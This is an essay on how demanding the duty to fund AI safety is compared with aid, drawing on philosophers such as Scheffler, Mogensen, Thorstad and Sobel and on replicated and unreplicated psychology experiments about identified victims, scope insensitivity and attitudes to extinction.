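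If AI companies and governments are responsible for preventing AI catastrophes, as a lifeguard is for rescuing swimmers, citizens should first try to make them do it by voting and campaigning for safety rules. Jones suggests that a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, could fund safety research. The industry would then pay for at least some of the research that donors now fund, much as a bystander who rescues a swimmer can bill the lifeguard.

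If the lifeguard still doesn't move, the bystander can swim out, but an AI safety donor often can't step in for those who fail to act. The donor can pay for research but can't delay a company's next model or pass a law. Even if there is a duty to take up the slack when others don't help, it covers only the part of the work that outsiders can do.

Cohen's worry about incentives is also stronger here than for aid, because there are only a few leading AI companies and they can see what the large funders do. A company could close its safety team and wait for donors to pay for the same research. Donors can reduce this danger by funding work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as independent tests of their systems or campaigns for stricter laws.

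## How much people may keep for themselves when the stakes are astronomical

Fair-share limits base what each person owes on what everyone else ought to do. A simpler limit lets people care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives. The best-known version is the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's agent-centred prerogative. It works tolerably well when the money would buy mosquito nets, but much less well when the future is at stake. The future could contain so many people that their interests would outweigh a donor's own, almost no matter how much extra weight the donor's interests are given.

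### Scheffler's multiplier

Consequentialism lets people attend to their own projects only as far as doing so is best for the world as a whole. Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, would instead let each person give their own interests a fixed multiple of the weight they give other people's. They may choose a worse outcome as long as the good they forgo is no greater than that multiple of the sacrifice needed to achieve it. They also remain free to do what is best, so a violinist who sells her violin to buy nets does nothing wrong.

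Scheffler rejected a cruder proposal, on which people must promote the good half of the time and may do anything in the other half. Each person would alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would be allowed to hurt people during the egoist half. A 10 percent pledge looks a little like this proposal, but people who have given their 10 percent still may not harm anyone.

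Mogensen writes the prerogative as a formula. An act is obligatory only if it produces the highest total of

*u*<sub>self</sub> + (1/*k*) × *u*<sub>others</sub>,

where *u*<sub>self</sub> is the person's own welfare, *u*<sub>others</sub> is everyone else's welfare added together, and *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 100, people must bear a loss only when it brings others a benefit more than 100 times as great.

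The formula sets definite limits on how much aid people must give. Suppose the accountant on $60,000 a year values their own life at $10 million, as American agencies would. Losing $5,000 is then one two-thousandth as bad for them as losing their life. If the money saves a child whose life is worth as much as theirs, they must give it whenever *k* is below 2,000. Each further gift of the same size is a greater loss to them. Assume that losing a given percentage of income is equally bad at any income, so that $5,000 matters twice as much to someone living on $30,000. With a *k* of 1,500, the accountant must then give $15,000 a year and may keep $45,000. With a *k* of 1,000 they may keep $30,000, and with a *k* of 1,800 they must give 10 percent of their income, the same as under the 10 percent pledge.

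These multipliers are already large. With *k* at 1,500, someone may put their own life ahead of 1,499 strangers' lives. Several critics, including Murphy, doubted that anything less than an extreme multiplier could keep the demands of aid reasonable, and they were considering only people alive now.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that the original prerogative also allows people to *cause* harm for their own benefit. With *k* at 1,500, the accountant could kill a stranger for any gain above about $6,700. Scheffler later modified the prerogative to avoid this. Some such change is essential, because otherwise the permission to keep one's money could also let the head of an AI company risk strangers' lives for profit.

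### Adding the future to the sum

If Earth supports at least a billion people at any time for another billion years, about 10<sup>16</sup> people will live in the future. Mogensen asks what the prerogative implies when all of them count:

1. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point means cutting it by one in 100 million.
2. One hundred-millionth of 10<sup>16</sup> lives is 100 million lives.
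3. If someone could achieve this only by dying, the formula would require them to die unless *k* were at least 100 million.

A *k* of 100 million, large enough to protect people from the demands of the far future, would also abolish the duty to save a child drowning in a pond. A stranger's whole life would count for no more than a hundred-millionth of the accountant's own, or ten cents if a life is valued at $10 million. The accountant could therefore let the child drown rather than pay eleven cents.

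The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> is conservative. Nick Bostrom gave a 1 percent chance to much larger estimates, in which people or their successors settle other stars and some minds run on computers. On that basis, he calculated that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10<sup>20</sup> lives. The value of *k* would have to be at least 10<sup>20</sup> to excuse someone from dying to achieve that reduction.

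Mogensen tests this figure by asking what risks people may refuse to take. On plausible assumptions about risk, nobody has to accept more than an *n*/*k* chance of death to save *n* people for certain. With 8.2 billion people to save and *k* at 10<sup>20</sup>, the limit is about one in 12 billion. Mogensen notes that an ordinary drive to the supermarket is far more dangerous. If cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, someone may refuse to cycle 16 feet even if doing so would save everyone alive.

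No single multiplier *k* both requires people to save a drowning child and excuses them from giving up their lives for a minute reduction in the risk of extinction. This is a problem even if, as a defender might say, a big multiplier is reasonable as long as it gives reasonable verdicts.

### Caps on sacrifice

Perhaps morality can never require certain sacrifices, however much good they would do. Scheffler leaves this possibility open in a footnote. If morality could never require more than a quarter of a person's income, the accountant would owe at most $15,000 a year, whether the future held 10<sup>14</sup> lives or 10<sup>50</sup>.

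Suppose that a year of pain is the most anyone must bear to save others. To use Pummer's figures, a woman who could save everyone alive by enduring 360 days of pain would have to do so, but she could refuse if it took 370. It is hard to believe that ten more days make such a difference when billions of lives depend on her. A defender of this limit can make it gradual, so that the duty fades out somewhere between six months and two years. That removes the sudden change, but there is still some amount of pain that nobody has to bear to save a billion people, or ten billion.

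Risk makes it harder to state a cap on what people must sacrifice. If the cap rules out any risk of death, someone might be allowed to refuse even to drive to a place where they could save a city, since they could die on the way. If it rules out only certain death, they might have to accept a 99 percent chance of dying. Capping the risk at, for instance, 1 percent avoids both results, but someone who must take a 0.9 percent risk to save humanity could then refuse a 1.1 percent risk.

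A cap on giving is easier to accept than a cap on pain or danger. Few people get the chance to save humanity by suffering, and a donor who stops at 25 percent rather than 26 forgoes only a small part of the good they could do. But a cap doesn't determine where the money goes, and the high-stakes argument might require giving the whole $15,000 to AI safety.

*A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* proposes replacing Scheffler's fixed proportion with a more flexible relationship between sacrifices and reasons. The multiplier could be small for money and grow as the sacrifice approaches a person's life. People would then have to ruin their shoes to save a drowning child, but would not have to die to reduce the risk of extinction slightly. But the accountant's money would still be a problem. A small multiplier on money gives little protection against a cause that might save thousands of lives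 for the price of a holiday, and a large one would excuse people from ruining their shoes to save the child.

### Freedom as well as welfare

Some demands don't make anyone worse off. A computer science student might be equally happy designing games or doing AI safety research. If the research has any positive expected value and the games have none, Scheffler's formula requires the student to do the research whatever *k* is, because *k* multiplies the welfare the student sacrifices, which is zero. Many people would say the choice of career still belongs to the student.

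Pummer's permitting reasons include autonomy, and Scheffler describes the prerogative in terms of projects and commitments, which can matter to people far beyond what they add to their welfare. Scheffler also counts "confinement", the narrowing of a person's options, as a burden in its own right, though Murphy doubts that it deserves separate treatment.

Permissions based on autonomy explain the student's freedom better than a multiplier on welfare does, but we still have to decide how much good these permissions can outweigh. The engineer on the night shift can't let a dangerous AI escape because they would rather choose for themselves how to spend the evening. If saving eight billion people outweighs the engineer's freedom, and a minute chance of protecting 10<sup>16</sup> people is worth more than that in expectation, then the same weighing will override the student's freedom too.

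The strength of the permission can't by itself justify treating the two cases differently. The engineer can almost certainly save living people, while the student has only a tiny chance of making any difference, and most of the people at stake may never exist. Anyone who thinks that tiny chances or merely possible people create weaker obligations has a reason to excuse the student that doesn't require an enormous permission.

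### How much is at stake

The astronomical numbers depend on the assumption that humanity will probably last a very long time if it avoids catastrophe soon. Many people who worry about extinction also think that the risk is high, and David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this belief is hard to reconcile with that assumption.

In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

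*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand. But whatever the risk is, an action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth no more than one extra century. Halving a risk of 20 percent raises the chance of surviving the century by ten percentage points, while halving a risk of 2 percent raises it by only one. But the future saved is ten times as long at the lower risk, so the two effects cancel out.

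More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950 present centuries when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 when it is 20 percent. If every century has the same value, and people could somehow cut the risk in *every* century from 20 percent to 18 percent, the gain would be five-ninths of a century.

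The best way to avoid this conclusion is to suppose that humanity is passing through a short time of perils, after which the risk will become very low. Thorstad illustrates this with someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can then expect a long life. That person should spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time they had.

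Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to pass. People may become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would cut the risk many times over. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but the technological progress that makes them rich could also create new dangers. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that had taken over the Earth.

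A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI will end the period of danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage such risks. This is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to fund AI safety, because if safe AI would make later centuries much safer, getting through its development could secure a very long future. But a single body with that much power might also be a permanent dictatorship.

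The table shows how much depends on this. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting an AI catastrophe. Where it models the risk by century, it assumes ten billion lives in each one. The last column gives the multiplier the accountant would need in order to keep $45,000 a year.

| What $5,000 pays for | Expected lives saved | *k* needed |
|---|---|---|
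| Mosquito nets | 1 | 1,500 |
| AI safety, counting only people alive now | 0.4 | 600 |
| AI safety, if the risk stays at 20 percent per century | 2.5 | 3,750 |
| AI safety, if the risk falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries | 4,000 | 6 million |
| AI safety, with 10<sup>14</sup> future lives | 5,000 | 7.5 million |
| AI safety, with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives | 500,000 | 750 million |

If the risk stays high, AI safety is about as demanding as aid, to within a factor of three. If the risk soon falls, AI safety is thousands of times more demanding. Thorstad concludes that pessimists about risk should worry mainly about the familiar demandingness objection, which concerns how much the rich must give to the poor. Thorstad also allows that some safety work may be cheap enough that its benefits to people now alive justify it.

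Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, keep the assumption that the future is very large and ask whether other kinds of help could affect it just as lastingly. In some economic models, the population can fail to recover from a disaster short of extinction, contrary to the usual assumption, because the number of children people have depends on their wages and wealth. In such a model, if a war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories and farms, the survivors would be as rich as before and have as many children, so the population would permanently be half of what it would otherwise have been.

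Saving lives could have a lasting effect for the same reason. Alexandrie and Eden consider spending $5,000 on nets to save a life and investing another $40,000, roughly the world's capital per head, for the person saved. The population is then permanently larger by one part in eight billion. Assuming 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, they calculate that $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for $100 spent on preventing pandemics.

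Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take the estimate literally, since it assumes that one model of family size will hold indefinitely. If land or other natural resources limit the population instead, it will return to its old level and the effect will disappear.

Even a reliable estimate would be bad news for a donor who wants to keep more of their income. It would weaken the claim that AI safety deserves priority over aid, but only by showing that aid is astronomically important too. With 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, $5,000 spent on nets and investment would add about 1,400 lives, and the accountant would need a multiplier of about two million to justify keeping $45,000.

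### What a lenient morality costs other people

So far we have counted only the helper's sacrifices. In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel asks why we shouldn't also count what people lose when they aren't helped. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Many people think a morality that requires Joe to give her a kidney asks too much of him, yet they don't call a morality too demanding when it lets him keep the kidney and Sally dies.

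The demandingness objection therefore depends on the assumption that the losses a morality *requires* matter more than the losses it *permits*. Someone who believes this has already rejected consequentialism, so the size of Joe's sacrifice can't be their basic reason for rejecting it. The word "demand" does normally refer to what a morality requires, but this doesn't rescue the objection, because a morality that demands less in that sense could still be much worse for people overall. Nor does it matter that the duty to help would never let up, since people who go without help get no break from their hardship either.

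Sobel also applies the argument to Scheffler's prerogative. Raising *k* from 1,500 to 1,800 lets the accountant keep another $9,000 a year, and nearly two more children die each year as a result. According to *Demandingness Objections in Ethics*, the challenge is whether such objections treat costs to the comfortably off as more important than costs to the poor.

This doesn't prove that the accountant must give more. They might argue that losses morality requires matter more than losses it allows, perhaps using Woollard's argument about owning one's body and belongings. But they can't object only on the grounds of how much they would lose, because the children would lose more. Sobel still accepts the original argument in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*.

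Mogensen thinks that Sobel's reply works for aid but fails for the far future. If the accountant keeps their money and humanity dies out, nobody who would have lived later bears a burden. If the future is merely worse than it could have been, the non-identity problem means that most of the people in it can't say the accountant made them worse off. Sobel had set aside cases like these, in which the population varies.

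The comparison may even count against consequentialism. If it requires donors to spend everything on the far future, they give up a great deal and people in poverty still get no help. A more lenient morality at least allows donors to help them. Mogensen had found the appeal to the poor an especially strong defence of utilitarianism, and finds the theory less plausible because that defence fails here.

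People whose lives are not worth living are an exception, because a morality that permits others to let such lives come about burdens the people who live them. This supports preventing futures full of misery, but it counts against simply preventing extinction, since a longer future would contain more such lives.

### Living victims and modest gifts

An AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who already exist, so Sobel's question arises again for them. If the accountant may keep the money, eight billion people face a slightly higher risk of death. A $5,000 gift to AI safety improves each person's chance of survival by only about one in 20 billion, while the accountant's loss is equivalent to one two-thousandth of a life. On that measure, the accountant loses ten million times as much as any one person gains. If the gift buys nets instead, each person covered gains about one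 1,400th of a life, which is more than the accountant loses.

Sobel anticipates this difference in a footnote. When a sacrifice would bring many people a small benefit each, none of them can complain of a larger loss if it isn't made. But anyone who relies on this must explain why the same total benefit counts for less when many people share it, and that is no longer a complaint about the size of the sacrifice. An *ex post* view would also give a different answer, since everyone who died in the catastrophe would lose a whole life.

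The strongest form of the demandingness objection to a duty of aid concerns the total of many gifts. A prerogative or a cap can limit that total, but given Sobel's argument, defenders of such a limit must explain why the children should bear the resulting loss.

With AI safety, the demandingness objection is strongest when the case for giving relies on future generations. A small reduction in risk can then be worth more than the donor's life, even after the donor's interests are multiplied by any reasonable factor. Sobel's reply does little to defend such a demand. If only people now alive count, AI safety is less demanding than bed nets on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate.

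A gift of $600 a year is 1 percent of the accountant's income, and if spent on nets it saves about an eighth of a child's life. Only a multiplier above 2,000 would excuse the accountant from giving it. Spent on AI safety, the same $600 saves an expected 0.05 of a life among people now alive, and a multiplier of about 800 is enough to excuse them. The gift costs the accountant $600 either way, so the multiplier is lower only because the gift is expected to save fewer lives. Someone who can easily spare the money can't plausibly say that $600 is too much to ask, so if they refuse to fund AI safety, they have to argue about the odds or about what we owe to future people.

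## What experiments show about intuitions on distant, statistical and unlikely victims

Arguments about long odds and future people usually rely on intuitions about cases. Pummer finds it permissible to save one person for sure instead of gambling on saving 600, and most of Unger's readers excuse the person who throws away the UNICEF appeal. If such reactions depend on details that don't matter morally, such as whether an appeal comes with a photograph, they are poor evidence of what people owe. Psychologists have tested how several such details affect people's judgments since the 1990s, but other researchers have failed to replicate some of the best-known results.

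### One hungry girl or three million children

A statistical victim is someone who will suffer harm but whom nobody can identify in advance. The children whom mosquito nets save are statistical victims, while the child in the pond is an identified one. Psychologists long thought that people give much more to identified victims.

The standard demonstration comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). The researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for completing an unrelated survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was facing severe hunger. Others read statistics, such as that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Participants who saw Rokia gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the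 statistics gave $1.17.

Half of the participants had first read a short lesson about this tendency. They gave $1.36 after reading about Rokia and $1.26 after reading the statistics, so the lesson made people more consistent only by making them less generous to Rokia. In a separate experiment with 159 people, those who saw only Rokia's story gave $2.38, while those who also saw the statistics gave $1.43.

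A picture also tells donors something about the victim, and that information might explain the larger gifts. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) removed that difference by never telling donors which family they would help. They asked people to help Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family, and told them either that the charity had already selected the family or would do so later. People gave more when the charity had already selected the family.

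Later work casts doubt on these findings. In 2016 Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of 1 percent of the variation. The three largest studies, one of which had 12,802 participants, found almost no effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same results, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, and put the correlation at 0.002. They also repeated the Rokia experiments, using hypothetical donations. Identification explained about 6 percent of the variation in gifts in the first Rokia experiment but essentially none in the new one. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists the new experiment as a failed replication.

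A related finding also did not replicate. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, reported that a picture and a name raise donations mainly when there is a single victim. Other researchers tested this by asking 1,835 Americans to imagine having $5 to give. Participants offered about $3 whether they read about one sick child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and faces. They offered less when the children were Russian than when they were American, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

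Very little of the effect remains. Both replications used imaginary money, so a photograph might still raise real gifts slightly, but there is no longer good evidence of a large difference. But all of these experiments compare written appeals with each other. They don't test how people react to a child drowning in front of them, so it would be rash to infer that people would respond to that child as they do to a statistic.

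### Distance and what comes with it

Usually, people near a victim can see the danger for themselves, belong to the same community and can help more effectively. Any of these could explain why nearby victims seem to have a stronger claim. Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments*, examined another such factor that also interests Kamm, the distance between the helper's equipment and the victim. They found that people can feel more obliged to help when the equipment is near the victim.

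The same two psychologists also ran five experiments that separated distance from direct information, shared group membership and effectiveness. Distance by itself made no difference to how obliged people felt. Pummer reached the same conclusion by comparing two boulder cases, and the experiments suggest that his reaction is common.

If distance itself has no effect, people who give little to charities abroad may be responding to something else that usually comes with distance. The lower offers for Russian children suggest that nationality is one such factor. Nationality would affect gifts to aid more than gifts to AI safety, which could also protect a donor's compatriots.

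### Large numbers and sure rescues

In a much-repeated survey, three groups of people said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this insensitivity to scope. It doesn't necessarily show that people think 2,000 birds matter as much as 200,000, because someone with only $80 to spare would give the same amount in each case.

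With human victims, larger numbers may even reduce help. *Helping one or helping many?* combines 41 studies with 13,259 participants and concludes that people give less help to larger groups of victims. The replication with the sick children found no such drop, but eight children attracted no more money than one, which is strange enough. (The $5 limit may be part of the reason, since many participants offered all of it.)

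People also respond to how many others are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, found that people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, revisited the question using the example of saving 4,500 people out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. According to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, three attempts to repeat the first of the 1997 studies found the opposite, with people valuing the rescue more when more lives were at risk. The number at risk seems to influence people's judgments even when the number saved is the same, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

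AI safety is an extreme case of this. To match aid, $1 billion spent on AI safety has to save about 200,000 lives in expectation, which sounds like almost nothing when described as 0.0024 percent of humanity.

Wording also affects how people choose between a sure rescue and a gamble. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the first group, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The second group had the same options, worded as 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78 percent preferred the gamble.

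In that example, both options save 200 people in expectation, whereas Pummer's gamble, a 1-in-300 chance of saving 600 people, saves twice as many in expectation as the sure rescue. His judgment might therefore have a better basis. Still, anyone who shares it should check whether they still hold it when the options are reworded. The sure rescue leaves 600 of the 601 people in danger to die, while the gamble offers a 1-in-300 chance that only one will die. The gamble may look more attractive when described this way.

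### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, but he thought the difference between the last two was much greater, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 percent of the population. They counted a participant as finding extinction *uniquely bad* if the participant thought going from 80 to 100 percent was a bigger loss than going from no deaths to 80 percent.

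The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British and 855 American participants to five versions of the question. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcome with no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
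| It makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Most participants answered as Parfit had predicted. Schubert and colleagues attribute the low figures in the first row partly to sympathy for the victims, which focuses people on the deaths. More people think about the loss of the species when the victims are zebras or when nobody dies, although the American result for sterilisation was too close to the first row to rule out chance. Reminding participants about the future had a larger effect, so many had apparently not considered the future before.

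The utopia version is harder to interpret because it gives people new information as well as drawing their attention to the future. Someone who thinks losing a wonderful future is worse than losing an ordinary one could answer the two versions differently without making a mistake in either.

The researchers also questioned people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who answered the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 86 percent found extinction uniquely bad. They may have chosen the cause because they held this view, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for it.

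People can think they must prevent human extinction without finding it uniquely bad. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether people have a moral obligation to prevent human extinction. The average answer was 5.7 on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes").

### How likely it has to be

People are much less keen on preventing extinction when they have to rank it against other goals. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight goals for society. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

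This isn't because people think extinction is very unlikely. In a survey of 185 Americans, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 percent. But the median participant thought the chance would have to be 30 percent for preventing extinction to be society's very highest priority. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

In the American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, but 71 percent set the likelihood required for that priority above their own estimate of the risk. At least a third of respondents must therefore have given both answers, which are inconsistent.

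Coleman and colleagues tried to make the size of the stakes clearer in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Asking about the city first lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent. Someone who ranked risks purely by expected deaths would set a threshold for humanity about 8,200 times lower than for the city, so even if they required certainty for the city, 0.012 percent would be enough for humanity.

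The lower threshold made no measurable difference to how participants ranked extinction against other issues. In another experiment, half of 568 Americans received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of them could do the calculations afterwards, but the trained group's thresholds and priorities were about the same as the untrained group's. Perhaps they had considered expected value and rejected it, or they didn't see how to apply it to extinction. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people may care more about relieving present suffering, a possibility they didn't examine closely in their surveys.

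Participants also rated how far different groups could reduce the risk if they wanted to, giving governments an average of 5.8 out of 7 and typical citizens 3.0. Someone who thinks ordinary people can do little has a reason to deny that they have a demanding duty, and that reason is a belief about the facts rather than a bias against distant victims. All these surveys took place between 2022 and 2024, so people who have since watched AI improve might answer differently.

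On willingness to pay, Coleman and colleagues found that the median participant wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on preventing extinction and guessed that it now spends 2 percent. The 11 percent would include other people's money as well as the participants' own. Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is based on the official value of a life, not on asking people about AI.

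Jones also uses the pandemic to gauge how much a society will give up to reduce a risk. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. That is roughly $3,400 per person at the current GDP per head of about $86,000, as reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Americans accepted this substantial loss to limit a danger they could see, so it is weak evidence of what they would pay to prevent one that many of them don't yet believe in.

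### The debunking argument

Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene use the origins of moral intuitions to argue that some of them deserve little trust. Greene suggests that people respond strongly to a victim in front of them because their ancestors lived in small groups, where they could help neighbours but could never save a stranger on another continent. Applied to charity, the argument runs as follows:

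1. People feel less obliged to help victims who are distant or whom they can't identify.
2. Distance and anonymity cause this weaker feeling, probably for evolutionary reasons.
3. Neither distance nor anonymity matters morally.
4. So the weaker feeling is no evidence that the duty is weaker.

The experiments give the second step less support than one might expect. If a photograph hardly changes what people give, its absence can't explain why they excuse someone who ignores a charity appeal. They may be responding instead to the many other people who could give, or to the fact that another appeal will follow. Some philosophers think these factors are morally relevant. The argument works better against favouring children of one's own nationality, a bias that the replication detected and that is hard to defend when a child's life is at stake.

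The third step is a moral claim, so no experiment can establish it. The philosopher Selim Berker makes this objection to Greene. A brain scan or a survey can show that distance influences a judgment, but showing that it shouldn't takes an argument, such as Pummer's matched cases. Psychology could then help explain why people who disagree are mistaken, but it can't show by itself that they are.

Explaining a judgment also doesn't refute it. Evolution probably explains why people fear snakes, and some snakes are dangerous. An explanation gives us reason to doubt a reaction only if people would have that reaction whether or not it was correct. That could be true of indifference to distant strangers, since natural selection would have done little to favor caring about people one could never meet. If so, the indifference isn't evidence against a duty to help, but this doesn't show that the duty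 exists.

### The same doubt about the pond

If evolution made people care too little about distant strangers, it may also have made them care too much about a child within reach. Small and colleagues say that people give inconsistently, but they can't tell whether people give too much to Rokia or too little to everyone else, because nobody knows the correct amount. Their participants became consistent by giving less to Rokia, whereas Singer wants readers of the pond example to become consistent by giving more to distant strangers.

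Singer can reply that his principle rests on reasoning, and that nobody needs to feel strong sympathy to see that preventing a death is worth ruining a pair of shoes. But many people accept the principle because of their reaction to the pond case, and it is much less persuasive without that reaction.

A better defence of the pond judgment is that it survives calm reflection. Someone who suspects their pity is an evolutionary accident can still point to what the child stands to lose and how little the rescuer gives up. Being less willing to help a child only because of the child's nationality has similar origins, but a person who discovers this reaction in themselves has no further reason to offer for it. This defence supports the judgment that the child must be saved, but it is less helpful for more precise judgments, such as how much money a rescuer must be ready to lose.

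### Which judgments about AI are in doubt

The judgment that extinction would be little worse than losing 80 percent of humanity seems to be an unstable first reaction, since a short reminder about the future doubled the share of British participants who disagreed with it. But half of those who received the reminder still held it, and they may have a good reason. Someone who thinks that people who never exist have no complaint would focus on the deaths in both cases, and the experiments can't show whether that view is correct.

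People's sense of how likely a catastrophe must be to deserve priority is also unreliable, because a question about one city shifted it so much. This should worry someone who dismisses a 5 percent risk from AI as too small to act on. It should matter much less to a donor to AI safety whose opponent accepts the 5 percent estimate and doubts only that the donation will reduce the risk.

These experiments suggest that people handle large numbers and gambles badly even at much more familiar odds, which supports Greaves and MacAskill's distrust of intuitions about tiny probabilities. But none of the experiments involved odds near one in ten billion, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for a $10,000 gift. Someone who sets those intuitions aside also still has to answer the arguments against fanaticism, because evidence that people reason badly about numbers doesn't by itself show that expected value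 is the correct standard.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least. The lack of an identified victim is not a very good explanation for the weak appeal of AI safety, because an AI that killed everyone would kill people whom the donor knows by name. The respondents also can't have been comparing how much harm each outcome would do, since extinction would kill the children too. They may have found extinction harder to believe or to do anything about. In that case, their reaction is mostly about the odds and is weak evidence of whom they think they owe a rescue.
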